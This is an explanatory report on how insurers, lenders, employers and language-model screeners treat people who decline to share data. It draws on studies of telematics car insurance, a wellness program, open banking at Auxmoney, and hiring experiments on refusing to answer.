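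The COMPAS dataset contains records of 7,192 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The fall in the water data is smaller than its margin of error. In the other three datasets, the model predicted a number. Its predictions for people whose field was blank were 81, 94 and 95 percent of those from the model that never used the field.

Filling the blanks with the mean or median instead of zero made little difference. The drop on COMPAS was 18.3 points with zeros, 17.6 with means and 17.9 with medians. Two tree-based methods other than random forests also rated people with blanks lower. On COMPAS, restricting the forest to shallow trees cut favorable predictions for people with blanks from 65.8 to 28.0 percent.

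The penalty made the predictions more accurate. On COMPAS, the error rate for people with blanks fell from 44.5 to 41.5 percent. But almost one in five refusers lost the favorable prediction, and the modest gain in accuracy suggests that many of those who lost it would not have reoffended.

The horse and water datasets had natural gaps, and the researchers created the blanks in the other six, so none of the blanks came from a person refusing to answer. In those six, the more unfavorable a person's value was, the more likely the researchers were to remove it, with an even chance of removal at the average. The experiment therefore shows how thoroughly an ordinary model exploits a link between refusing and having something to hide, but not how strong that link is among real people. Lin's survey found that willingness to share correlated only weakly with any trait, which gives some reason to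 think the link may often be weaker than in the experiment.

### Guessing the withheld fact from other data

An insurer can also infer the missing fact from information other than the refusal, and then it makes no difference whether the person refused, forgot or was never asked.

Suppose the required information includes occupation, and among drivers who shared their records, night-shift workers brake hard more often. The insurer can apply this pattern to night-shift workers who refused. It still prices them at E[cost | required information], so it has kept its no-inference promise, although it needed other people's driving records to make the estimate so precise. Buying location data for the same purpose would probably have broken its no-collection promise.

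This kind of guess can be too favorable to refusers. An insurer that assumed refusers drove like the 40 first-round sharers would estimate their cost at $300, when they cost $800. Because of that gap, an insurer would still want to know who refused.

*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models what happens to people who disclosed nothing when a firm shares data about someone similar. In Sun's example, an insurer sells a policy worth 3 to some customers and 1 to the rest. It does best to charge 3 to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy at 3, and 1 to everyone else. A customer whose chance it puts at 30 percent pays 1. Then a retailer tells the insurer that another customer with similar tastes pays premium prices. If that raises the insurer's estimate for the first customer to 36 percent, the price triples, and the first customer may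 go without a policy that was worth buying at 1.

The disclosure can also help people, since it may pull an estimate back below the line. Sun finds that the harm is greatest for customers whose estimates it pushes just over the line. In the model, the effect disappears under perfect competition because sellers can no longer charge more to people who would pay more. This is less reassuring for drivers, because competing car insurers do have to base prices on what each customer is likely to cost.

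Removing a field from a document often leaves the fact in the rest of the text. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of 620 artificial résumés and nine language models, found that demographic facts could still be recovered from the prose after the obvious fields were removed. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) imagine a harder case, in which a cancer survivor uses a legal right not to declare a past cancer to an insurer. The survivor once told a chatbot with its memory feature switched on about a fear of relapse. When later asked to help with an insurance questionnaire, the chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. These details reveal the cancer, and the insurer's software rates the survivor a higher risk.

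### Defaults that someone wrote down

A refusal can also count against a person because a rule sets the default for blanks, as in chatbot age checks. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages from how they used it, default to the under-18 version when in doubt, and let adults prove their age to get the full version. An adult who declines to prove their age can be left with the under-18 version.

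A provider can adopt such a rule while believing that most of the people it restricts are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users without proof of age are minors. There are nine adults for each minor, so restricting everyone is justified if giving the adult version to a minor is more than nine times as bad as giving the teenage version to an adult. If 600 of the 900 adults then prove their age, 300 adults and 100 minors remain, and the rule is justified if the first mistake is more than three times as bad as the second. The default therefore becomes easier to justify as more adults comply, much as the price for drivers who don't share their data rises when good drivers share theirs.

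Retraining will not remove a rule of this kind, because the rule did not come from the data. The rule can also prevent lenders from collecting the data needed to test it. Of the 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012 in *Hidden Tails*, 23,097 had no standardized credit score, and none of those led to a loan. The file does not record why the scores were missing, and perhaps few applicants had refused to provide one. But a lender that rejects every applicant with a blank never learns how many would have repaid.

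### Language models as screeners

Firms can now use a language model to judge an application without training it on their own past cases. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for lenders. Ordinary code first works out warning signs, such as late payments. A language model called Jev then estimates the probability that the applicant's occupation makes trouble with repayment likely and the probability that this applicant will have trouble. The system multiplies the two to get a risk score.

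In data from the lender Home Credit, 31 percent of applicants had no occupation on file, which the system recorded as "not stated". Jev gave them a median occupation risk of 0.21, against 0.14 for applicants with a stated occupation. All else equal, that makes the final score 50 percent higher. The model had been given no repayment records from this lender, so it had not learned the penalty from them the way the insurer's formula did.

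Yang and colleagues concluded that the answer reflected the missing field, and overrode it with a neutral 0.14. This is also a written default, and it works in the applicant's favor. It may not remove all of the blank field's influence, because Jev answers the second question from the same file, which still contains the words "not stated". Some of the difference could also be legitimate, because an applicant without a job has no occupation to state, and the occupation question also asked about type of income.

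The closest thing to a direct test of "prefer not to say" comes from hiring. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five language models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate said they had a disability, one said they had none, and one answered "I do not want to answer". The models had to pick one candidate for each of 16 occupations, over about 102,000 trials.

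All five models picked the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the refuser more often than the candidate who disclosed a disability. Adverse inference would produce this order, since a refuser might or might not have a disability and so would rank between the other two. GPT-4o-mini put the refuser last, which no guess about disability can explain. The model either penalized the refusal itself or gave some credit for openness or diversity to the candidate who disclosed a disability.

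A forced choice between identical candidates turns even a slight leaning into a win, so these results are weak evidence of how often a refusal would lose a real applicant a job. *Beyond the Name* found that forced-choice tests can make unbiased models look biased. The five models were also small or are now old. Few published tests of newer models address this exact question, and asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for testing its choices. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested, including GPT-5.2, leaned toward the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others. Kamruzzaman and Kim's models might have given equally fair answers about disability if asked for their opinions.

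A language model may also treat a blank as a sign of low risk. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) gave models hospital records in which some laboratory tests read "Not measured" and had them judge the patient's risk. One sample answer treated the missing tests as a sign that the patient was stable. This is a sensible reading of a hospital record, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. A model that read insurance forms the same way would underestimate the risk of people who refuse to answer.

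All these models received a phrase that marked the gap, but a language model may not notice when a fact is simply absent. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with pieces removed, and asked which pieces were gone. The documents included poems, number sequences and computer code. The best average score was 71 out of 100, although three of the models scored nearly 99.5 at finding lines added to a poem. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which relates one part of a text to another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that later models still had some trouble noticing omissions when checking AI-written clinical notes.

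The layout of a form may therefore matter a good deal. A model is more likely to miss a refusal if the form leaves out that applicant's line than if it prints "I do not want to answer" next to the applicant's name. Leaving out the line is weak protection, though, because a firm that asks everybody the same questions can find the gaps with a few lines of code.

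## Insurance: drivers and employees who decline monitoring

An insurer that offers monitoring soon learns what its refusers cost, but it rarely tells anyone else. One large American car insurer, which has stayed anonymous, opened its records to two economists. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, followed more than a million of its drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. They could see each driver's premiums, claims and monitoring results, and they matched these with over 50 million price quotes from the company and its main rivals. (This is Yizhou Jin, not the Jin who ran the laboratory game on disclosure.)

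The company invited new customers to plug a device into their car that logged mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Customers had to decide whether to accept before they saw the prices of different levels of cover. The company told them what it would track but not how it turned the readings into a discount. Customers who accepted got an average of 4.6 percent off the first six months' premium, however they drove. The readings then raised or lowered the renewal price. The average driver who completed the program got 7 percent off at renewal, and the discount lasted beyond that.

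Apart from those discounts, refusers and sharers paid the same price, and the company had not raised its prices when it launched the program. This left refusers no worse off than before, so the company met the no-detriment standard in this period.

Only 10 to 20 percent of customers finished the program. Of those who started, 27 percent quit, nearly all during a two-month grace period when the company showed them their projected renewal discount and let them leave without penalty. Jin and Vasserman count these quitters as unmonitored, since they in effect reversed their decision after seeing how they were doing. The quitters' claims were only 4 percent below those of people who had never signed up.

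In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers who had finished the program made 22 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The best-scoring fifth of them made 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40 percent more.

The drivers in that worst fifth shared records worse than the silent price implies. None of the 100 applicants does this, because they know exactly what their records will show. The company's customers had to agree to monitoring before they had a record, and many must have misjudged how they drove or what the company would hold against them. Plenty of the drivers who refused monitoring were safer than that worst fifth.

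### Safer drivers, or drivers on their best behavior

Drivers who accept monitoring might make fewer claims because careful people tend to accept it, or because people drive more carefully while monitored. Only the first explanation makes a refusal informative. Drivers who decline go on driving as before, so an improvement among those who accept is no evidence that those who decline are riskier.

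Jin and Vasserman could separate the two because the device came out of the car after the first six months, which let them compare the same drivers' claims with and without it. Claims also change over time for unrelated reasons, so they subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. The table gives the average number of liability claims per driver in a six-month period, before adjusting for age, car or driving history. It covers drivers who stayed with the company for at least 18 months.

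| | First six months | Each later six months |
|---|---|---|
| Finished monitoring | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Unmonitored | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Difference | 0.013 | 0.005 |

After the device was removed, the monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.007 while the other group's fell by 0.001, so monitoring had reduced the monitored drivers' claims by 0.008. After adjusting for everything the insurer uses in its pricing, Jin and Vasserman estimate this reduction at 0.009 and the total gap between the groups in the first six months at 0.014. Safer driving under observation therefore explains 64 percent of the gap. Drivers who finished monitoring had the device for 142 days on average, and over a full six months the same effect would cut a driver's claims by about 30 percent.

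The other 0.005 remains when drivers are not being monitored. It reflects who signed up, and amounts to about 11 percent of an unmonitored driver's claims. The paper's other estimates of the difference in underlying risk are larger, at 17 percent in a rough calculation and 21 percent in a full model of drivers' choices. The simple comparison after monitoring gave 22 percent. The direction of the difference is therefore well established, but its size is somewhat less certain.

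If the device taught lasting good habits, the remaining difference would overstate how much careful people select themselves into monitoring. Jin and Vasserman looked for such learning, using drivers' earlier speeding violations, and found no clear sign of it. They also warn that the 30 percent applies to volunteers. People who refuse a monitor may be less able to change how they drive, so compulsory monitoring would probably reduce claims by less.

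If an insurer simply compared the claims of drivers who accepted monitoring with those of drivers who declined it over the first six months, it would find a gap nearly three times as large as their ordinary driving would produce.

### How much the refusal adds to a premium

Suppose the 100 applicants behaved like this company's customers, so that 15 share and cost 22 percent less than the other 85. The average across all 100 is still $600, so refusers cost about $620 each and sharers about $484. An insurer that charged refusers exactly what they cost would add $20 a year to their bills, or $10 if the true gap is 11 percent. In the original example, refusers paid $400 more when the chain ran to its end.

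A refusal carries so little information here because 85 of the 100 applicants refuse. Their average cost therefore cannot be far from the overall average. If 80 of the 100 shared their data and the 22 percent gap stayed the same, the remaining 20 would cost an average of about $728.

### Why the chain stopped so early

Most safe drivers were still unmonitored, so the insurer could have raised the price for refusers and started the chain of opt-ins. Jin and Vasserman argue that this would not have been profitable, mainly because drivers dislike monitoring and other insurers compete for them.

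Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept the device, about 12 percent of a year's liability premium. This figure corresponds to the disclosure cost that the earlier example set at $150. They inferred it from drivers' choices, by working out what each driver stood to gain from monitoring and then calculating how strong a dislike of monitoring would explain why so few accepted. The company also changed the sign-up discount over time, which helped because it showed how many more people accepted a better offer.

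The rewards were small by comparison, with the sign-up discount and a typical renewal discount coming to about $44 in the first year on the average six-month liability premium of $380. That would be enough for a driver who didn't mind being watched, but not for one with an average dislike of it.

The $93 is what remains after financial incentives are accounted for, so it covers more than privacy. It may include the bother of installing the device, the effort of driving gently for months, or a misunderstanding of how the program worked. The model also assumes that drivers look only one year ahead. The discount lasts longer, so if drivers plan further ahead, their dislike of monitoring must exceed $93 to explain why they decline it.

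Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more, whereas in the earlier example every driver disliked it equally. Disliking monitoring is therefore a slight sign of risk, so even people who refuse only because they dislike it cost a little more to insure than average.

Competition limits a surcharge in another way. Every state in the study requires drivers to buy liability insurance, so a company with no rivals could keep raising the price of refusing until everyone accepted the device. But this company's customers could leave. In one representative state, it charged an average of $335 for a basic level of cover, while one rival charged $263 and another $511. Drivers are slow to switch, however, and the average customer passed up $284 a year by not taking a better offer, so the company had some room to charge more.

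Jin and Vasserman calculated that the company would profit most by offering a sign-up discount of 22.1 percent instead of 4.6 percent and adding a 2.7 percent surcharge for drivers who decline monitoring. The surcharge would apply only for the first six months and would be about $10 on the average liability premium. Even with these prices, monitored drivers would rise only from 3.0 to 4.4 percent of the whole market.

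The company did not surcharge unmonitored drivers, mainly to appease state regulators, some of whom dislike any price increase. The model suggests that it gave up little by doing so. But the model holds rivals' prices fixed and assumes they have no monitoring programs, which was true until late 2016 in the three states it covers. Drivers can avoid a surcharge by switching to a rival only if some rival still accepts unmonitored customers at the ordinary price. Jin and Vasserman expect their results to hold as monitoring spreads, though they could not test this.

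They also asked what would happen if the company had to give its monitoring data to competitors. Rivals could then lure away the drivers who had proved safe, so the company would have less reason to pay people to sign up. The most profitable sign-up discount would fall to 8.3 percent, and fewer drivers would accept monitoring. According to the model, consumers as a whole would lose, but drivers who refuse might gain slightly, because refusing reveals less about a driver when fewer people share.

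By September 2022, Jin's CV listed the paper under a slightly shorter title and recorded that the *Journal of Political Economy* had invited a revision. In the abstract under that title, Jin and Vasserman keep the 30 percent estimate, the large gains in profit and welfare, and the conclusion that forced data sharing would hurt consumers. They no longer write that drivers' reluctance keeps the unmonitored group from unraveling. They now write that it limits how heavily the company can profit from monitored drivers later. The change need not mean they have abandoned the earlier explanation, but that explanation depends on a model of what would have happened under other prices, whereas the gap in claims comes directly from the company's records.

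### Employees who skip the health program

Many American employers run wellness programs, which offer staff health checks and encourage healthier habits. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) designed one at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Among nearly 5,000 of the university's more than 12,000 employees, they randomly decided who could join and how much money each could earn by taking part. Just over 56 percent of those eligible joined, according to the 2018 working paper.

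In the year before the program began, the people who declined to take part had spent more on medical care than those who joined, and their habits were less healthy. Wellable, a wellness company, quotes the 2018 paper's figure for the spending difference, $1,574 a year.

Jones and colleagues found that the program led more employees to have health screenings but had no significant effect on health care spending, although that comparison alone might suggest that it saved money. Employees randomly assigned to the program group, including those who declined to take part, spent $566 a month on health care, against $562 for employees who could not join, according to NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program*. The results were precise enough to rule out 83 percent of earlier estimates of such programs' effects on medical spending and absence from work. Most research on these programs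 has compared participants with non-participants, according to Payne, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*. Much of it has therefore probably credited the programs with the good health of the people who sign up.

Monitoring itself accounted for most of the gap in drivers' claims. The gap among the Illinois employees existed before the program did, so all of it reflects who chose to take part. Declining was also more informative there than in car insurance, because more than half of the employees took part. If a health insurer used these figures to charge each group its expected cost, someone who declined would pay about $880 a year more (0.56 × $1,574) than if the insurer ignored the choice. Part of that difference might disappear once the insurer allowed for age and other facts it already had.

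This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Employees were offered money for taking part, so unhealthy ones could earn it as easily as healthy ones. According to Wellable's summary, employees with mid-range medical spending were the most likely to join, so those who declined must have included some with the lowest spending as well as some with the highest. Perhaps people who never see a doctor see little use in a health check. If an insurer charged everyone who declined an extra $880, some of its healthiest customers would pay it because they weren't interested.

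Jones and colleagues suggest that a wellness program could save an employer money without improving anyone's health, if it helps attract and keep employees who cost less to insure. AnPac's discount for families who tracked a teenager's driving worked similarly.

### Monitoring since 2016

The company's drivers made their choices about a decade ago, when monitored policies were rare. Such policies made up less than 4 percent of the American market in 2014, by one industry estimate. By 2017, insurers serving more than 60 percent of the market offered some monitoring option.

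Recent figures on how many drivers accept monitoring are hard to find. Grieve reported in *To Save Money on Insurance, Drivers Are Agreeing to ‘Incredibly Intrusive’ Monitoring* that rapidly rising premiums were leading more people to consider sharing their driving data in return for savings. Figures are also scarce for fitness tracking, which the life insurer John Hancock rewards with lower premiums through its Vitality program.

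New cars may change this more than new discounts. Under a partnership with Tesla, the insurer Lemonade prices policies partly by how drivers use the car's computer-assisted driving. The market research firm EMARKETER predicted in December 2025 that monitored insurance would become a standard product as drivers looked for lower premiums, and it expects the United States to have 203 million drivers of internet-connected cars by 2029. Such forecasts often overestimate how many customers will sign up. But a driver whose car already records every trip has no device to install, and some of the $93 presumably reflected the bother of installing one. If sharing then became the usual choice, refusers would move from something like the $620 case toward the $728 case.

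Ben-Shahar (2023) reported in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* that California prohibited insurers from tracking drivers and that other states limited the practice. Californians have no monitoring to refuse, so insurers there cannot hold a refusal against them. Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the restrictions do far too much harm, because monitored drivers have fewer accidents and restricting monitoring therefore leads to more deaths. The 30 percent fall in claims gives his argument some support, although the effect may fade once the device is removed, as it did for Jin and Vasserman's drivers.

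### Whether anyone pays for refusing

There is good evidence that both drivers and employees who decline monitoring cost more to insure on average. The evidence that insurers charge them for refusing is much weaker, and the car insurer whose prices economists have examined most closely did not.

Drivers who quit the program after the two-month grace period received the largest surcharge it allowed, as if their missing readings had been the worst possible. Grossman and Milgrom expected a suspicious buyer to make that inference, though the company may have meant the surcharge only as a deterrent. About 97 percent of quitters left within the grace period, so fewer than one in 100 drivers who started the program could have paid the surcharge.

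Employers have sometimes openly charged people for refusing to join wellness programs. *Promising Practices in Promotion of Healthy Weight* (2008) describes a health care provider that first rewarded staff for joining, with a $200 credit toward health insurance and later with up to $190 a year on a debit card. It then began charging employees and spouses on its health plan who did not take part about $30 per pay period, or $770 a year. Healthy employees owed the surcharge too. The employer may have been trying to increase participation rather than estimating what refusers cost, but they owed the same amount either way.

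A car insurer could do the same only openly. American insurers must publish their pricing rules in every state except Wyoming, so anyone who read the filings could find an explicit charge for declining a monitor. A rise in the standard rate to pay for sharers' discounts would be harder to spot, because the insurer need not mention refusal in the filing. To prove that refusers were paying for the program, someone would have to know what the insurer would otherwise have charged. Jin and Vasserman could check because they had the company's prices from before the launch. That comparison gets harder as a program ages, because the cars, repair costs and customers change.

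## Credit: borrowers who keep their bank data private

A car insurer needs a device in the car to learn how somebody drives, but a lender can learn how an applicant handles money from existing records at the applicant's bank. Under *open banking*, the applicant can let a new lender read those records. Since 2018, banks in the European Union have had to give another firm access when the customer agrees, over a connection that can keep the customer's password hidden from that firm. Applicants could always send in bank statements, but open banking makes sharing the records much easier.

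Bank account records show when wages arrive and where the money goes. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) quotes Dan Kettle of the lender Pheabs, who said that a lender might turn an applicant down or charge more if the records show repeated gambling or other expensive loans.

American open banking rules are still unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in October 2024, and a federal court suspended its compliance dates a year later, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. In August 2026 the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

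### Two lenders that both make mistakes

A model by He and colleagues describes what happens to borrowers once they have this choice. In the model, good borrowers always repay, while bad ones still want the loan but never repay. Borrowers know which kind they are, but lenders know only the odds, the ratio of good to bad borrowers among people with similar credit scores.

A traditional bank and a newer online lender compete for each borrower, and each runs its own credit test. Good borrowers always pass, but bad borrowers sometimes fail, more often when the lender has better data and software. Before open banking, the bank has the better test because it holds the account records. Once the online lender can read those records too, its better software makes its test more accurate than the bank's.

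Neither lender sees the other's result, so each faces what economists call the *winner's curse*. A borrower may accept a lender's offer because the other lender identified a bad borrower and offered nothing. The lender with the weaker test is more exposed to this problem, so it sometimes makes no offer even to applicants who pass. The stronger lender is therefore sometimes the only bidder, which lets it charge more.

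Some borrowers, whom He and colleagues call privacy-conscious, never share, whether they are good or bad. The rest choose. Lenders see who shared and revise the odds for each group:

odds among sharers = original odds × (fraction of good borrowers who share / fraction of bad borrowers who share)

odds among refusers = original odds × (fraction of good borrowers who refuse / fraction of bad borrowers who refuse)

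He and colleagues prove that if any borrowers share their bank data, bad borrowers refuse at least as often as good ones, because only bad borrowers stand to lose from a more accurate test. So a refusal never raises a lender's opinion of a borrower and usually lowers it.

### How every borrower can lose

Suppose there are 1,000 borrowers, 800 good and 200 bad, and no lender may charge more than 36 percent interest. The bank's test catches 40 percent of bad borrowers. The new lender's test catches 35 percent without the account records and 80 percent with them. These figures for the lenders come from a numerical example by He and colleagues. Suppose also that 25 of the borrowers, 20 good and 5 bad, would never share their records.

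Under the model's formulas, the other 780 good borrowers and 188 of the bad ones share their bank data, while 7 bad borrowers choose to refuse. That leaves 32 refusers, 20 good and 12 bad, so the odds that a refuser is good are only about 1.7 to 1.

| | Before open banking | Shares | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrower's average interest rate | 21.1% | 22.0% | 36% |
| Good borrower's chance of a loan | 100% | 100% | 85% |
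| Bad borrower's chance of a loan | 80% | 51% | 51% |

Everybody is worse off, including the 780 good borrowers who chose to share. Refusers are worse off because the new lender does not lend to them. It has only its weaker test for them and would lose money on them even at 36 percent. The bank charges refusers the maximum, only breaks even, and turns away some who pass its test.

Borrowers who share their data are worse off because lenders now compete less for them. Before open banking, the new lender made no offer about 25 percent of the time when an applicant passed its test. Now the bank is the weaker lender, by a much wider margin than the new lender was, and it makes no offer about 35 percent of the time. The new lender can raise its rates, and the two lenders' combined profit rises from 1 cent to about 7.5 cents per dollar borrowers request. Unlike the insurer of the 100 drivers, which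 made no profit, these lenders keep part of what borrowers lose.

Lenders now charge 36 percent to borrowers who refuse to share their bank data, so a good borrower does better to share it and pay 22 percent. If the rate for refusing were still 21.1 percent, a good borrower would refuse.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that account records make the new lender's test much better than the bank's. If they improved it only to 45 percent, good borrowers who shared would pay about 20 percent, less than before. He and colleagues also find that the effect disappears if two similar new lenders compete, since neither has an advantage to exploit.

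It also requires nearly everyone to be willing to share. In this example, if more than about 5.5 percent of borrowers refused on principle, good borrowers who shared would gain, because more bad borrowers could hide among the refusers, leaving fewer among the sharers. In the model, the terms for people who refuse on principle stay the same at best.

### What happened at a German lender

Nam, in *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, studied 2.3 million people who applied to Auxmoney, Germany's largest online consumer lender, for loans between January 2018 and May 2022. Applicants supplied details such as their income and expenses, and Auxmoney got their credit scores from the credit bureau Schufa. Applicants could then choose to let Auxmoney read their last four months of bank transactions. On the application screen, Auxmoney mentioned an average discount for sharing and warned that the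 data could lead to a rejection or a higher rate.

Over the whole period, only 8 percent shared their bank data. The rate rose from 4 percent in 2018 to more than 25 percent by the end, counting repeat applications.

Nam matched each of 188,453 sharers with a refuser of similar age, income and credit score who had applied in the same year and through the same channel, such as a price comparison website. The table shows how sharers' results differed from those of similar refusers, in percentage points. The default figures come from a smaller set of loans.

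| Credit score | Approvals | Interest rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | +1.5 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Second | +8.5 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Third | +11.7 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Worst group | +3.8 | −0.6 | too few loans to tell |

Approvals rose most in the third group, where many applicants were close to the borderline. Auxmoney approved about 26 percent of refusers and 38 percent of sharers in that group. In the best group, it already approved about 87 percent of refusers, so sharing mostly got applicants a cheaper loan. On €10,000, the lower rate would save roughly €200 in the first year, yet more than 93 percent of applicants with the best scores refused. Many people evidently either strongly dislike handing over bank records or didn't believe it would help them. Sharing at Auxmoney was far from the nearly universal level that He and colleagues' worst case requires, and sharers did gain.

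Each gain in the table is the difference between applicants who shared their data and similar applicants who refused. To find out whether refusers also became worse off in absolute terms, Nam grouped similar applicants and tracked refusers' approval rates as more people in their group shared. When the proportion of sharers rose by 10 percentage points, refusers' approval rate fell by 0.1 points. At that rate, if sharing rose from zero to 25 percent, one more refuser in 400 would be denied credit.

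That loss is very small compared with the 11.7-point gap in the third group. It fits the car insurer calculation, where so many drivers refused that refusing revealed little. But Nam's estimate relies on the growth of data sharing over time, so other changes at Auxmoney during those four years could have hidden a larger effect. The estimate also covers only approvals, and refusers may have paid higher interest rates than they otherwise would have.

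### Why applicants with low scores shared more

At Auxmoney, people with the worst credit scores were about 30 percent more likely to share their bank data than people with the best scores, after allowing for age, income and other differences. Under a simple version of the unraveling argument, the safest borrowers would share first.

The argument is about applicants who look the same to the lender. The lender already required everyone's credit score, so sharing bank data could show whether an applicant was safer than their score suggested. Within each of the top three score groups, borrowers who shared their data did default less. Applicants with poor scores could hope that sharing would bring both approval and a lower rate, while those with good scores could expect to gain mainly on the rate.

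Nam adds that low scores are less accurate, so people who have them have more to correct. The evidence is that predictions of default based on scores had larger errors in the lower-scoring groups. But the measure used, the average squared error, also rises simply because defaults are more common, as they are among people with low scores, so it doesn't show that their scores are less accurate.

Need for money may also affect who shares their bank data. Sharers had more outstanding loans than refusers and were less likely to own a home. Some may have shared because they expected the lender to reject them otherwise.

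Whether a refusal looks good or bad depends on what else the lender knows. Refusers at Auxmoney had slightly better credit scores on average than sharers, so a lender with no scores might have taken a refusal as a mildly good sign. Among people with the same score, a refusal was a bad sign. A lender that charged for refusing would charge some groups more often than others. A 48-year-old was 2 percentage points less likely to share than a similar 38-year-old, and women were slightly less likely than men.

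### Whether sharing made the difference

Matching can only balance characteristics the researcher observes. Auxmoney also used data on how applicants behaved online, which Nam did not have. If sharers looked better in those data, they would have received better offers even without sharing.

Nam's best evidence comes from 6,380 people who applied several times on the same day, first without sharing their bank data and then with it. Comparing each person's own applications removes the effect of any differences between people that stayed fixed that day. With sharing, approval rates rose by 3.5 percentage points in the best group, 9.3 in the second, 9.2 in the third and 4.2 in the worst, and interest rates again fell in all four.

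This makes it unlikely that the gains come entirely from hidden differences between people. But the same-day applicants are unusual. They averaged more than five applications each, and many presumably reapplied because they disliked the first answer. Those who then decided to share probably expected their records to help. The comparison shows how sharing affected them, but it doesn't show how sharing would affect people with bad records, who have good reason to refuse.

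Nam also calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to make the approval results statistically insignificant. In the best group, it would have to make sharers' odds of sharing five times those of similar refusers, and in the two lowest groups more than twenty times. The results are least robust in the second group, the largest in the matched sample, where odds about one and a half times as high would be enough if the same difference also strongly affected approval.

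Sharers may have defaulted less often because they were already safer borrowers or because Auxmoney charged them lower rates. Among borrowers paying the same rate, sharers and refusers defaulted about equally often. Auxmoney's higher rates for refusers therefore roughly matched their risk on average, although the higher rates may have caused part of that risk.

Newer evidence on refusers is scarce. *Opening doors to open finance* (Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid adoption of data sharing in several countries, but adoption figures do not measure how many people refuse when a lender asks. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data*, which discusses research published as late as 2025, still relies on an early draft of Nam's paper for evidence on what happens to refusers. Good evidence of lenders that openly reject or surcharge everyone who withholds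 bank data is at least as hard to find.

### Rejecting an application as incomplete

A lender could avoid judging a refusal by treating the application as incomplete. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, allows this within limits. According to the credit union association NAFCU, an application is complete when the lender has everything it regularly obtains and considers for that type and amount of credit, so lenders partly decide what "complete" means. If a lender asks everyone for bank records and regularly uses them, an application without them may count as incomplete. A lender like Auxmoney, which made the records optional and decided most applications without them, would find that much harder to argue.

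A lender with an incomplete application has 30 days to make a decision or send a notice of what is missing. If the applicant does not respond to the notice, the lender can treat the application as withdrawn and need not send a denial, according to Compliance Cohort's *ECOA Incomplete Application Notice*, so a borrower who withholds bank data can end up without a loan or an explanation.

Under the CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may deny an application for incompleteness only if the applicant could provide the missing information and the lender has too little data to decide without it. If the lender has enough data and turns the applicant down, it must give the specific reasons, and "missing information" cannot be one of them. The reasons must also match the factors the lender scored.

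These two requirements are awkward for a lender whose model has learned to lower an applicant's score for a blank field. The true reason for the denial would be the refusal, which is very close to the reason the lender may not give. The interpretation does not forbid lenders to score a refusal, though. A lender also need not explain how a factor counted against someone, so it might write "bank account information". The regulation's sample denial letter includes "unable to verify income", which could be true of an applicant who withheld bank records and had no other proof of income.

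Applicants who refuse to share their bank data and get a loan at a higher rate have less protection than those who are denied. Under Regulation B, an applicant who accepts a more expensive loan than the one requested generally receives no statement of reasons. In Nam's data, refusing only slightly reduced the chance of approval for applicants with the best credit scores, who mostly paid for it through higher interest rates.

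## Hiring: applicants who leave a question unanswered

A lender or insurer that rates people lower for withholding a record is guessing what the record contains. An employer can do the same, but people deciding whom to hire or trust also seem to dislike the refusal itself, even when they think the withheld information is favorable.

### Disliked for declining

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, reported seven experiments that compared people who admitted something bad with people who chose not to answer. In the first, 126 participants read questionnaires that two potential dating partners had filled in about bad behavior, such as stealing or failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One person gave the same answer to all five questions. The other gave that answer to three and ticked "choose not to answer" for the other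 two.

Almost 80 percent of participants preferred a person who had answered every question to one who had left two blank, according to Discover's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*. Even when the first person had answered "frequently" to every question, 64 percent preferred them. Adverse inference cannot explain this, because participants who assumed the worst about the two blanks would have rated the two people equal, and anyone less suspicious would have preferred the person who left them blank.

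The hiring experiment shows the same thing more directly. Participants chose between two job applicants who had been asked for the lowest grade they ever received on a final exam. One had put an F, and the other had chosen not to answer. The Los Angeles Times reported in *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016) that 89 percent would hire the applicant with the F, although they guessed that the other applicant's grade was higher. They also thought the applicant with the F was more trustworthy. John said in the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016) that she had first expected people to be imagining the worst about the missing answer, but repeatedly found that this did not explain the effect.

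Leemann and colleagues assumed that a refusal has no bearing on a person's cost once the insurer knows the withheld fact. John's participants did not treat refusal that way. They thought the hidden grade was better and still thought less of the person who hid it. (GPT-4o-mini, which ranked a candidate who declined a disability question below one who disclosed a disability, may have picked up something similar from human writing.)

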